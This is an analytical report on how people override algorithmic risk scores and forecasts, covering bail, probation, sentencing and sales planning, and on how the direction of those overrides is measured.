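# Human overrides of automated and collective decisions: which way they go, why, and how vetoes are designed and tested

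## What an override is and how its direction is measured

An override is a person's decision to replace the outcome that a system, rule or group has recommended or reached. Courts, lenders, hospitals and employers often use computer-generated scores and recommendations, and in many of these places a person makes the final decision. A bail judge, for example, may detain a defendant despite seeing a risk score and a recommendation to release. Overrides are also possible without computers, such as where a judge can set aside the sentence a jury has chosen.

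One can ask whether overrides improve decisions, and also which way they go. For example, people with the last word may tend to jail more or fewer defendants than the algorithm would, or to turn down more or fewer loans. The direction differs between settings and also depends, more than one might expect, on how one counts overrides.

### Predictions, recommendations and vetoes

A prediction is a system's estimate of how likely an outcome is, without any instruction about what to do. A recommendation is an action the system proposes, and it requires someone to apply a cut-off or a rule to the prediction. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), an ethnography of the American officers who prepare risk reports for bail hearings, describes the steps in Virginia. The officer assigns points for attributes such as employment and history of drug abuse. The points add up to a score, which determines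 the risk level. A decision table then combines the risk level with the type of charge to produce the recommendation, "release" or "detain".

The cut-off for high risk does not follow from the data. Suppose a model puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 35%. Whether that counts as high risk depends on how many harmless people one is willing to jail to stop one dangerous person, because a lower cut-off catches more of the people who would reoffend but also flags more who would not. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this choice normative rather than empirical, which seems right.

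Nobody can therefore override a prediction that comes without a recommendation. A judge who hears "35%" and detains the defendant has not overridden anything, because she was not told what to do at 35%. Recommendations also affect judges' decisions beyond the effect of the predictions behind them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as evidence that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. One such consequence could be blame, and this report uses "reputational cover" to mean the protection from blame that decision-makers get by following a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) consider decision-makers who respond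 too strongly to recommendations, and discuss algorithms that strategically withhold them.

A human veto is the power to block an AI decision, either by withholding a required approval or by stopping a decision that would otherwise stand. An override is one use of that power. A plain veto cannot replace the decision with another, so it is often a one-way override, able to change outcomes in only one direction. If software grants loans by itself but a clerk must approve each refusal, the clerk can only help applicants, while the reverse arrangement lets the clerk only hurt them. A written rule can impose the same limit, for instance by letting staff raise a risk level but never lower it. The rule then determines the direction of every override, so counting overrides by direction reveals nothing about the staff.

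### The broken leg

The classic argument for letting a person overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' judgement with statistical prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell his example. A sociologist's equation for predicting whether people will go to the movies on a given night gives Professor X a probability of .84 for Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X fractured a femur a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, so nobody would keep the .84 estimate.

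The equation has no variable for hip casts because they are too rare to be worth including. But there are many kinds of rare fact, and Grove and Meehl grant that together they could apply to a sizable group of people. This is a good reason to let a human override the equation.

They doubted that the example carries over to parole boards or admissions committees. The cast is decisive because anyone can see it and everyone knows how it limits a person's ability to go out. A board member who senses that a prisoner has changed for the better has neither advantage. Grove and Meehl add an arithmetical argument. Where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were correctly spotting broken legs in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. In 136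 studies comparing the two methods, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, the formula was more accurate in 64, and the two were about even in 64. Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' broken-leg overrides tend to be wrong.

This is too strong for the 64 even studies. When the outcome is yes or no, exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so equal accuracy overall means that the clinicians were right in about half of them, which is no different from chance. The argument also includes clinicians who never saw the formula's answer. Their disagreements were not strictly overrides, because they had no recommendation to replace.

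Grove and Meehl also noted that in many disagreements, perhaps most, the clinician has no special fact and is weighting the same facts as the formula, but less well and less consistently. These errors could outweigh a smaller number of deliberate, well-founded countermands. Telling clinicians to stop countermanding would then make things worse, because they would give up the well-founded countermands and keep weighting the facts badly. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They recommended that, if research confirmed this pattern, clinicians should generally defer to the equation and countermand it occasionally, in clear-cut cases.

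### Some hard cases

One pretrial officer told Riley that when a defendant is on the border between a recommendation to release and none, the officer goes back and changes the entries for employment and drug history to see whether the result changes. Usually it doesn't. In the few cases where it does, the officer sometimes keeps the new result. Keeping it is an override, because the officer disliked the tool's first recommendation and sent the judge a different one, but the file shows that the officer followed the tool.

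Two officers in one Virginia agency read the employment question differently. One counts a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, the other at 30. They will sometimes give the same defendant different scores, but neither has overridden anything, because each settled the input before any recommendation existed. Riley uses "override" more broadly, for all the ways officers shape what goes into the tool or comes out of it. That suits her aim of finding out how much discretion survives in a supposedly standardised process, but it is too broad for measuring direction, which requires an original recommendation to compare with the outcome.

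Hidden overrides are a serious problem for anyone who works from official records. Virginia's guidelines ask officers not to override more than 15% of the tool's recommendations, and a formal override requires a written justification to the court. Officers can stay under the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report, hoping the judge will then depart from the recommendation. Riley sorts these behaviours by four attributes: whether rules or conventions govern them (formality), whether they leave a record tied to a particular officer (traceability), who witnesses them (observability), and whether they break an explicit rule (enforceability). She deliberately omits direction, because officers with similar motives may push opposite ways. If formal overrides went mostly towards detention and hidden ones mostly towards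 release, a count from the case-management system could show the wrong overall direction.

A judge who never looks at the score but happens to do what it recommends has neither overridden it nor deferred to it. Override rates count disagreement, so a low rate could mean that judges follow the tool or that they would have made the same decisions without it. A low rate therefore does not prove automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Measuring how much a recommendation influences judges requires comparing decisions made with and without it, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, or comparing what happens to nearly identical defendants on either side of the cut-off.

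Overrides are harder to classify when a warning can only be dismissed. Suppose prescribing software flags a dangerous combination of drugs, and a doctor dismisses the warning and prescribes both. If the warning amounts to "do not prescribe this", the doctor has overridden it. But every override of such a system goes towards more treatment, because the software has no alert for a drug the doctor should have prescribed and didn't. Researchers could correctly find that 100% of overrides favour treatment and learn nothing about doctors from it. If the warning only states a fact, such as that the patient has weak kidneys, dismissing it isn't an override, because it recommended nothing. The wording of an alert may not make clear whether it is a recommendation or a statement of fact, so researchers have to decide how to classify it and report their decision.

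### Three ways to measure direction

An override is harsh if it leaves the person concerned worse off than the recommendation would have, and lenient if it leaves that person better off. These labels fit bail decisions well, but they fit less well where two people have opposed interests, as when a social worker decides whether to remove a child from a parent. A sales forecast isn't about a person, so an override of one can only be called upward or downward.

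With those labels one can measure direction in at least three ways:

- the share of overrides going each way, out of all overrides;
- the override rate by recommendation, which is the share of cases with a given recommendation that people override, counted separately for each recommendation;
- the net change in outcomes, for example how many more or fewer people sit in jail than if everyone had followed the tool.

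The rate and the number of overrides can indicate opposite directions in the same data. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The city's tool recommended detention for defendants with the highest score for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations. They overrode detention recommendations at a higher rate, but more of their overrides were toward detention because the tool recommended release far more often.

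By those rates, the judges look lenient, because they rejected over half of the tool's recommendations to detain but only about one in eight of its recommendations to release. The next example applies the same two rates to 1,000 hypothetical cases, with two different mixes of recommendations.

| Recommendations | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides | Harsh share of overrides | Net change in people detained |
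|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 release, 100 detain | 108 | 54 | 67% | +54 |
| 800 release, 200 detain | 96 | 108 | 47% | −12 |

In the upper row, two-thirds of overrides are harsh, and detentions rise from the 100 that the tool recommended to 154. In the lower row, most overrides are lenient, and detentions fall from 200 to 188. The judges respond to each kind of recommendation in the same way in both rows. The rows differ only in the caseload or in the cut-off that the tool's designers chose.

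Harsh and lenient overrides balance when $h(1-d) = l\,d$, or $d = h/(h+l)$, where $h$ is the override rate on release recommendations, $l$ is the rate on detention recommendations, and $d$ is the share of cases in which the tool recommends detention. With $h$ at 12% and $l$ at 54%, they balance when $d$ is about 18%. The city's share was slightly lower, at 16%, so harsh overrides outnumbered lenient ones by roughly 101 to 86 per 1,000 cases. This fits the published totals, in which the tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants and 83% were released before trial. So although the judges look lenient by their override rates, they left the jail population about where the tool's recommendations would have put it, or slightly higher.

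The gap between 12% and 54% is weaker evidence of lenience than it looks. A judge who never opened the report and released 83% of defendants regardless of score would override 17% of release recommendations and 83% of detention recommendations. Those rates lean further towards lenience than the real ones, yet she would detain slightly more people than the tool recommends. Anyone who ignores the score and releases more than half of all defendants will override detention recommendations at a higher rate than release recommendations. The real judges fell somewhere between ignoring the tool and always following it, because Angelova and colleagues found that release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

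When a decision has only two possible outcomes, the net change is in the same direction as most of the overrides. With more than two outcomes, the directions can differ. If a judge cuts nine recommended sentences by a month each and raises one other by two years, 90% of her overrides are lenient, but the total time served goes up by 15 months.

Coding a decision as having only two outcomes can hide harsh overrides. The bail study counts a defendant as released if he got out before trial, including by paying money bail. None of the tool's release recommendations involved money. They were for release without conditions or with check-ins by phone or in person. But 37% of the defendants who got out had faced monetary conditions at the first hearing. Even if these included every defendant released against a detention recommendation, in at least a fifth of all cases the tool recommended release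 without payment and the defendant had to pay. On a finer scale those cases are harsh overrides too, and there are about twice as many of them as there are harsh overrides in the published count. Angelova and colleagues had reasons for the simpler coding, including that the tool's own choice is between release and detention. That coding may do little damage to their question, which was about accuracy, but it matters a lot for measuring direction.

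### The ceiling effect

On any scale with ends, a person overriding a decision can only move it up from the lowest level and down from the highest. I'll call this the ceiling effect, though it also applies at the floor.

 

Suppose a tool rates defendants as low, medium or high risk, and an officer favours neither harsher nor more lenient ratings. She wants to move 5% of the defendants in each group up a step and another 5% down a step. The tool rates 600 defendants low, 300 medium and 100 high. She raises 30 of the low group but can't lower any. She raises 15 of the medium group and lowers 15. She lowers 5 of the high group but can't raise any. That makes 45 moves up and 20 down, so 69% of her overrides are harsh, entirely because of where the tool placed people. The medium group, where she can move defendants either way, shows the even split in her decisions.

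For this reason, the middle of a scale is the best place to look for a lean. A choice between release and detention has no middle, so every override of a release recommendation is harsh and every override of a detention recommendation is lenient, whoever makes it. The pretrial officers in the bail study, who could recommend an override to the judge, did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. Because 84% of the original recommendations were for release, officers who picked cases at random would have produced 84% harsh overrides. Any lean should therefore be measured by how far the officers' share of harsh overrides exceeded 84%.

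### Where a lean can come from

If the count is sound and the overrides go mostly one way, there are three explanations, and only one of them is a fault in the decision-maker.

The judge may have a different decision threshold from the tool's, meaning the level of risk at which a decision-maker switches from one action to the other. In a simple model, she releases a defendant when the expected harm is smaller than the benefit of release. If $p$ is the chance of misconduct, $C$ the harm it would do and $B$ the benefit of release, she releases when $pC < B$, or $p < B/C$. Someone who thinks misconduct is four times as harmful as release is beneficial will detain above 25%, and someone who thinks it is five times as harmful will detain above 20%. If the tool uses 25% and the judge 20%, she will override every release recommendation between the two figures and no others. All her overrides will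 be harsh, even if she makes no mistake about the facts.

If a judge differs from the algorithm only in her threshold, her overrides all go in the same direction and cluster near the cut-off. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode in both directions, so a single threshold shared by all of them cannot explain the totals, though a mixture of strict and lenient judges might. To tell whether a judge differs in more than her threshold, Angelova and colleagues shift the algorithm's cut-off until it releases the same share of defendants as she does, then compare misconduct among the people each would release. If only her threshold differs, the two misconduct rates will be identical.

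She may instead have private information, meaning facts available to her but not to the system. Meehl's hip cast is a pure example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples, and distinguish these from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, which may sway her but carries little or no information about risk. Private information can produce overrides mostly in one direction even when the person using it has no bias in that direction. In the bail study, officers' reports flagged aggravating factors that the algorithm did not use in about 10% of cases, and defendants who received harsh overrides were more likely to have such a flag. If the flags were accurate, a judge who weighed them properly would be right to detain some people the tool would release.

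Directional bias is the remaining lean of overrides to one side that neither the facts of the cases nor the decision-maker's legitimate aims explain. A judge who detains at 20% because she takes victims' losses very seriously produces the same record as one who does so because she dreads the headlines. Matching release rates does not help to tell them apart, because it removes the difference in severity that needs explaining. Identifying bias therefore requires a standard from outside the data, usually the law. Bail judges in the city could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas sentencing judges may also weigh aims such as retribution, so a lean that would be suspect at a bail hearing could be proper at sentencing. The officers in Riley's interviews are a less clear case. Some overrode release recommendations for drug users because they feared that the defendants would die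 at home, a danger outside the tool's definition of public safety. Whether that is a bias or a better aim than the tool's depends on what one thinks pretrial detention is for.

The clearest evidence of directional bias comes from events that should not affect a decision, whatever threshold the decision-maker uses. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the bail study, reports that the less accurate judges released fewer defendants in the work periods after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious felony while on pretrial release.

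## Overrides of risk scores in courts and probation

Many probation offices rate people on a scale with several levels. Officers can move people in the middle levels either up or down, so overrides there can show whether officers lean one way. In the American federal system, almost every override raises the risk level. Most of the Canadian studies also found that officers lean upward, though one found the opposite. The pattern among judges is less clear. The typical judge in Kentucky or Virginia rejected more than half of the recommendations for lenience, but judges have also treated some people more leniently than a tool would have.

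### Federal probation officers

Federal supervision in the United States covers people on supervised release after prison and people sentenced directly to probation. An officer scores each person on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items on criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitude to supervision. The total score, from 0 to 18, determines the person's initial risk level: low (0–5), low/moderate (6–9), moderate (10–12) or high (13 or more). This level guides how closely the officer supervises the person. Officers may raise or lower the level if they think the score misstates the risk of reoffending, but a supervisor must approve each change.

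*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level in 27,480 cases, or 10.6%. Of these overrides, 99.1% raised the level and about 254 lowered it. The share of people at the highest level rose from 8.5% to 15%.

Raising someone's risk level changes how officers treat them. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covers 58,524 assessments from the first 16 months of the same period. When officers left someone at the low level, they had about 1.1 contacts a month with that person or with relatives, employers and others who knew them. When they moved someone from low to high, they had 3.1, close to the 3.3 for people who had scored high. The probation office also paid for treatment for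 55% of the low scorers whose level officers changed, against 10% of the other low scorers. Some of these people may have welcomed the treatment, so "harsh" is a slightly crude word for a raised level, but it generally means more intrusion.

### How much the ceiling effect explains

Of the people whose level officers changed, 46.5% started at the lowest level and could only go up, while 0.1% (33 people) started at the highest and could only go down. These limits might explain most of the tendency for overrides to go up.

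It produced rather little. Suppose officers raise a fixed share of the people at every level that has one above it, and lower the same share at every level that has one below it. If $b$ is the share of all people at the bottom level and $t$ the share at the top, the upward share of overrides is

$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t)+(1-b)}$$

In the federal data, $b$ was 31.7% and $t$ was 8.5%, so if officers had been even-handed, 57% of their overrides would have been upward, far below the observed 99%.

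A different calculation takes the starting levels of the overridden cases as given and assumes that overrides from the middle levels split evenly between up and down, so about 73% of all overrides would go up. Using that figure as the baseline understates the officers' lean toward raising levels, because they chose whose level to change and hardly ever chose anyone from the top. Comparing the two ends of the scale avoids this problem, because officers can only raise people from the bottom and only lower people from the top. They raised about 15.5% of the people at the bottom and lowered about 0.15% of those at the top, a hundredfold difference. From the two middle levels, 98.5% of 14,681 overrides went up.

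### Sex offences and written policy

Federal policy encouraged much of this. It lists four grounds for an override: a sex-offender classification, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and youth combined with an extensive criminal history. Cohen and colleagues call overrides on these grounds "policy" overrides and all others "discretionary". Officers must write a full justification for each discretionary override. Policy overrides made up 52% of the total. The policy allows officers to raise or lower a risk level, but all four grounds are reasons for concern, and no more than a handful of the 14,252 policy overrides lowered a level.

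Most policy overrides concerned sex offences. People under supervision for a sexual offence were 3.1% of the caseload but 26.3% of those whose level officers changed, so officers changed the level of roughly nine in ten people supervised for such offences. About 93% of the overrides in this group moved the person to the highest level. Among people in the group who had scored low, the figure was 90%.

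This was partly an intake procedure, because policy at the time recommended that officers start sex offenders at the highest level, investigate, and then move down those who did not belong there. Both federal studies counted overrides at the first assessment, so they would have recorded the precautionary increase but could have missed a later reduction.

Discretionary overrides better show what officers do when no policy calls for a higher risk level. Of these, 98% raised the risk level, as did 96.5% of those that started at a middle level. But for the 2016 study, Cohen and colleagues searched the written justifications and found that officers had cited a policy ground, such as a sex offence or serious mental illness, for 45% of the overrides they filed as discretionary. After the researchers moved those to the policy category, about 90% of the remaining discretionary overrides from the middle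 levels still raised the risk level. So the policy makes the upward tendency look stronger, but most discretionary overrides go up even without it.

In the larger study, officers' written reasons cited substance abuse in a quarter of the discretionary overrides. Mental health, failure to comply with conditions, and a violent history or propensity each appeared in 12–14%. More than half of the reasons concerned things that the PCRA already scores, which Cohen and colleagues describe as double-counting. They allow that an officer may think the tool gives too little weight to a factor such as a serious addiction. But Grove and Meehl were worried about this kind of disagreement, over how much weight to give facts the formula already includes.

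Other officers cited electronic location monitoring or unpaid fines. Both take up an officer's time, so some officers seem to have raised the level to match the workload, without thinking the person was more dangerous than the score implied. These overrides are harsh in effect, but they are poor evidence that officers overestimate risk.

### Whether the raised levels predicted better

If officers were spotting dangers that the tool had missed, the new levels should have predicted rearrest better than the old ones. Cohen and colleagues measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

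| Type of override | AUC of the original level | AUC of the new level |
|---|---|---|
| Sex offender | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 0.67 | 0.56 |

These figures cover only the tenth of the caseload whose levels officers changed, so the loss of accuracy across all supervised people was much smaller. The fall to 0.51 for sex offenders was almost unavoidable, because a rating that puts nearly everyone at the same level cannot distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people. The discretionary overrides are a fairer test of officers' judgement, and the AUC for those cases fell by only 0.04.

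Cohen and colleagues also matched people whose supervision levels officers had changed with others who had similar scores and backgrounds. Among people at the same level, the odds of rearrest were nearly 60% lower for those whose levels had been changed. This is weaker evidence against the officers' judgment than it seems, because an override moves someone to a higher level than people with the same score. Comparing people within a level therefore compares the overridden person with people who scored higher, and they would probably be rearrested more often even if officers had chosen whom to override at random.

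The 2016 study has a simpler comparison, between people with the same original risk level. Within a year, police rearrested 4.2% of the people whom officers moved from low to high and 4.0% of those whom officers left at low. The figures were 10.8% and 10.9% for people who started at low/moderate, and 21.0% for both groups who started at moderate. On average, the officers had not picked out people who were more likely to be rearrested than others with similar scores.

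Perhaps they had, and the closer supervision then prevented the extra crimes. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation in the 2020 study because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both sets of levels cover the same 27,480 people, so the overall rate would have been identical whatever supervision achieved. A better reply is that supervision would have had to cancel the extra risk almost exactly at three separate levels, which is possible but unlikely.

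The rare downward overrides appear more accurate. In the larger study, officers moved 175 people down to the low level, and police rearrested 9.7% of them within two years, compared with 18.7% of everyone who started at low/moderate and had an override. In the smaller study, the rate for people moved from low/moderate to low was also closer to the rate for their new level, but this rests on four arrests among 62 people. This pattern may be because officers lower a level only when the case for it is very clear, but raise levels on much weaker grounds.

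### Canada and Ohio

Several of the other studies concern the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) or related risk tools, which are widely used in Canada. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) tested the LS/CMI on people convicted of sex crimes. According to Cohen and colleagues' review of earlier research, officers overrode the tool for 35.1% of 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes and for 15.1% of 24,245 people convicted of other crimes. Across both groups, they raised the risk level for 14.9% of people and lowered it for 1.6%.

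Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario*, found a similar pattern among 40,539 people in Ontario. Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdottir (2016) studied 388 young Canadians assessed with a youth version of the tool. Staff overrode the risk rating for 74% of those who had committed sexual offences and 41.6% of the rest, and every override raised the rating.

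*Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) is the clear counterexample. It studied 3,646 Canadians on probation or out of custody. Staff made 237 overrides, 144 downward and 93 upward.

| Study | People | Share overridden | Upward share of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2020) | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% |
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% |
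| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 | 16.5% | 90% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 | 59% | 100% |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |

Guay and Parent studied the same tool as Wormith and colleagues, so the tool alone doesn't determine the direction of overrides. Local rules, office culture or the mix of people assessed may matter. If the sample with the 61% downward share had many people at the upper risk levels, there was more room to move down, and some of that share would be a ceiling effect.

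Risk levels after overrides predicted reoffending less well than the original levels in all five studies, including the one in which most overrides were lenient. The evidence from Ohio is weaker. In McCafferty's (2015) weighted sample of 11,008 young people there, staff overrode the tool in just 7% of cases, and the rate varied by county. Cohen and colleagues report that prediction was slightly worse after the overrides, but the difference was not statistically significant.

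Some of these researchers had a stake in the tools. Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI, as his co-authors disclose, and Lowenkamp helped construct the PCRA. This is a reason to read their comments on accuracy with some care, but it matters less for the direction of overrides, which anyone with the records could count.

### Judges and recommendations for lenience

Kentucky and Virginia both adopted risk tools to reduce the number of people in jail or prison. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare the tools' recommendations with the judges' decisions.

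In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. For every defendant the tool rated low or moderate risk, the default became immediate release without a secured money bond, which is money the defendant must put up first. Judges could still override the default. If they had always followed it, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

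The median Kentucky judge granted release without money bond to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation nearly two-thirds of the time. The override rate in the mid-Atlantic city was only 12%, partly because that study counted defendants who paid money bail as released. Under that definition, Kentucky's 67% release rate would mean that judges rejected about a third of the recommendations, still almost three times the mid-Atlantic rate.

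Virginia used its tool at sentencing, first in a pilot in the late 1990s and then statewide from 2002. The tool covered people with no violent convictions who had been convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines had already recommended jail or prison. The legislature wanted to identify the 25% who posed the least risk and divert them. Diversion could mean probation, a community sanction, or a shorter jail sentence for someone who would otherwise go to prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have increased the diversion rate by up to 25%, but the rate fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion.

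The brief covers only recommendations for lenience, so every override it counts is toward a harsher outcome, and only the size of the override rates is informative. A rejection rate of about 60% means the reforms changed little.

Much of this looks like judges deciding cases as they had before the tools, which need not mean that they set out to resist them. A Virginia judge who jailed a low-risk offender was overriding the risk tool but following the sentencing guidelines, which had recommended jail or prison. Judges also diverted offenders whom the tool had not recommended for diversion. If the tool recommended a quarter of eligible offenders, as the legislature had asked, judges must have diverted roughly three in ten of the others to reach 33% overall.

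Judges also varied widely. Some Kentucky judges granted release without money bond to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others almost never did. In Virginia, the strictest judges diverted around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. An average across judges therefore hides the difference between those who usually follow the tool and those who rarely do. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that elections and reappointment push judges towards severity, but the method of selection can't be the whole explanation, because judges within the same state differ so much.

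### When the judge is more lenient than the tool

Judges in Virginia also overrode the state's risk tool to be more lenient. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, notes that following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and that judges avoided some of this increase by systematically departing from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, summarising later work by Stevenson and Doleac, list age, marital status and employment among the traits associated with more lenient departures, while being Black was associated with harsher ones. Judges therefore overrode the same tool in both directions, some by declining to divert low-risk offenders and others by taking pity on the young.

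Pruss's own study concerns Pennsylvania, where courts began using a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some did not know it existed, or where its output was supposed to appear.

For defendants at low or high risk, the tool advised these judges only to order more information, usually a presentence report. It did not recommend a sentence, and the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk scores from what judges saw after years of public opposition. A presentence report can take 60 days, and a low-risk defendant with a minor charge might spend that time in jail. One judge overrode the tool in the lenient direction, refusing to keep people in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so", even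 though the tool was meant to reduce imprisonment.

Judges may also be more lenient than a tool about money bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a common American pretrial tool. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. The tool's recommendations produced more false alarms than judges did when deciding alone, which suggests that it was too quick to recommend cash bail. If so, many of the overrides were probably lenient.

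Judges do not always cancel out a reform. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63). They call the reduction small. It would lower a 50% incarceration rate to 39%, which seems worthwhile if it is real, but more than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias. New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after a bail reform that included a risk tool, but the reform changed other things too, so the tool may explain only part of the drop.

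### The case for harsh overrides

A probation officer might object that the accuracy figures ignore the severity of new crimes. Officers care about how bad a crime would be as well as how likely it is, and a 5% chance of a rape may justify closer supervision than a 30% chance of shoplifting. The AUC figures weight all new arrests equally, whether for a felony or a misdemeanour. An officer who raised the levels of people likely to do grave harm could therefore make prediction of "any arrest" worse while using her time sensibly.

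Cohen and colleagues' 2016 study also counted arrests for violent offences alone. These arrests roughly indicate that, if officers were trying to predict violence, their overrides added little to the tool's scores. Within a year, 0.6% of people moved from low to high were arrested for a violent offence, the same rate as among low scorers left in place. Among people who started at low/moderate, the rates were 2.7% for those moved to high and 2.2% for those left in place. The rate was 8.7% among people whose scores put them at the highest level.

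This is weak evidence about the worst crimes, because a rate of 0.6% among 1,272 people is about eight arrests, in a category that runs from assault to homicide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that arrest records also miss unreported crimes. An officer who thinks a particular man might attack a child could be right to watch him closely, even though no statistical test of this size would confirm her suspicion.

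The gravity defence also fits the written rules awkwardly. Federal officers may override a score when they believe it misstates the risk of reoffending, which is a question of probability. Gravity is relevant to persistent violence, one of the policy grounds for an override, but it can hardly justify raising a level for drug use. In 2017 the federal system added a violence assessment to how it sets supervision levels. That seems a better way to account for gravity than a separate judgement in each case, since the tool can apply it to everyone.

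Many officers regarded sex offenders as untreatable and thought it right to err on the side of caution. It was also reasonable to doubt whether a general risk tool works for them. Later research cited by Cohen and colleagues found that the PCRA does predict general and violent reoffending in this group, and that many sex offenders have lower rearrest rates than the average person on supervision. The federal system has since told officers to finish the background investigation before assigning a level.

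Sentencing judges can also defend overriding a low risk score on grounds of retribution or deterrence, which the score does not measure. Some Virginia judges may have wanted to divert people from jail but had too few alternatives in their area, although Stevenson and Doleac note that diversion was also rare in many populous counties.

Even Cohen and colleagues would keep overrides, though they want officers to use them sparingly. Officers who lost the power might supervise low-risk people more intensively anyway, or adjust the answers they enter until the score rises, much as some of Virginia's pretrial officers adjusted theirs. Cohen and colleagues mention suggestions from tool developers and others that the override rate should stay below 10%, or perhaps 2–3%. The federal rate was already close to 10%, and such a limit restricts only how many risk levels officers change, not whether they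 raise or lower them.

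## Overrides in forecasting, lending, hiring and medicine

Almost every override by American federal probation officers raises someone's risk level. A new crime can show that an officer was too lenient, but when a person stays out of trouble, nobody can tell whether the extra supervision was unnecessary. Planners, lenders, managers and doctors face different consequences for their mistakes, and their overrides are not always cautious. Planners raise sales forecasts slightly more often than they lower them. Doctors often leave out a drug that the guidelines recommend. In lending, the direction probably depends on what the loan officer stands to gain, and in hiring there may be no consistent direction.

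### Sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods use software to forecast from past sales how much of each product customers will order. Planners then change the forecast where they think they know better, usually in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. This counts as an override because the company would have planned its stock around the software's forecast if the planners had not changed it.

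Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a drug company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, and more often moved it in the wrong direction. Their working-paper version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports that planners changed 61–92% of forecasts at the three manufacturers but only 8–14% at the retailer. Across all four companies, it lists 7,062 increases and 5,801 decreases, so 55% of the changes were upward.

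The next table gives the average error before and after each kind of change. The error is the gap between forecast and demand as a percentage of demand, and the researchers trimmed the most extreme 2% of values.

| Change | Forecasts | Software's error | Error after the change | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
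| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

The error columns exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they measure error as a percentage of demand. This penalises forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low, and so counts against anyone who raises them. A forecast of 200 when demand is 100 has an error of 100%, but a forecast of 100 when demand is 200 has an error of only 50%. The median is less sensitive to huge errors, and at the manufacturers the median error of the raised forecasts fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad forecasts raised the average error there. At the retailer, even the median error doubled.

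A 55% upward share shows that planners lean upward only if demand exceeded the software's figure less often than that. One can work out how often it did from the shares of wrong-direction changes. At the manufacturers, planners raised 54% of the forecasts they changed, and demand exceeded the software's figure in about 49% of them. At the retailer, planners raised 56%, and demand exceeded the software's figure in 37%. By this measure, planners leaned upward a little at the manufacturers and a lot at the retailer. The ceiling effect hardly matters here, since a forecast has no upper limit and usually starts well above zero.

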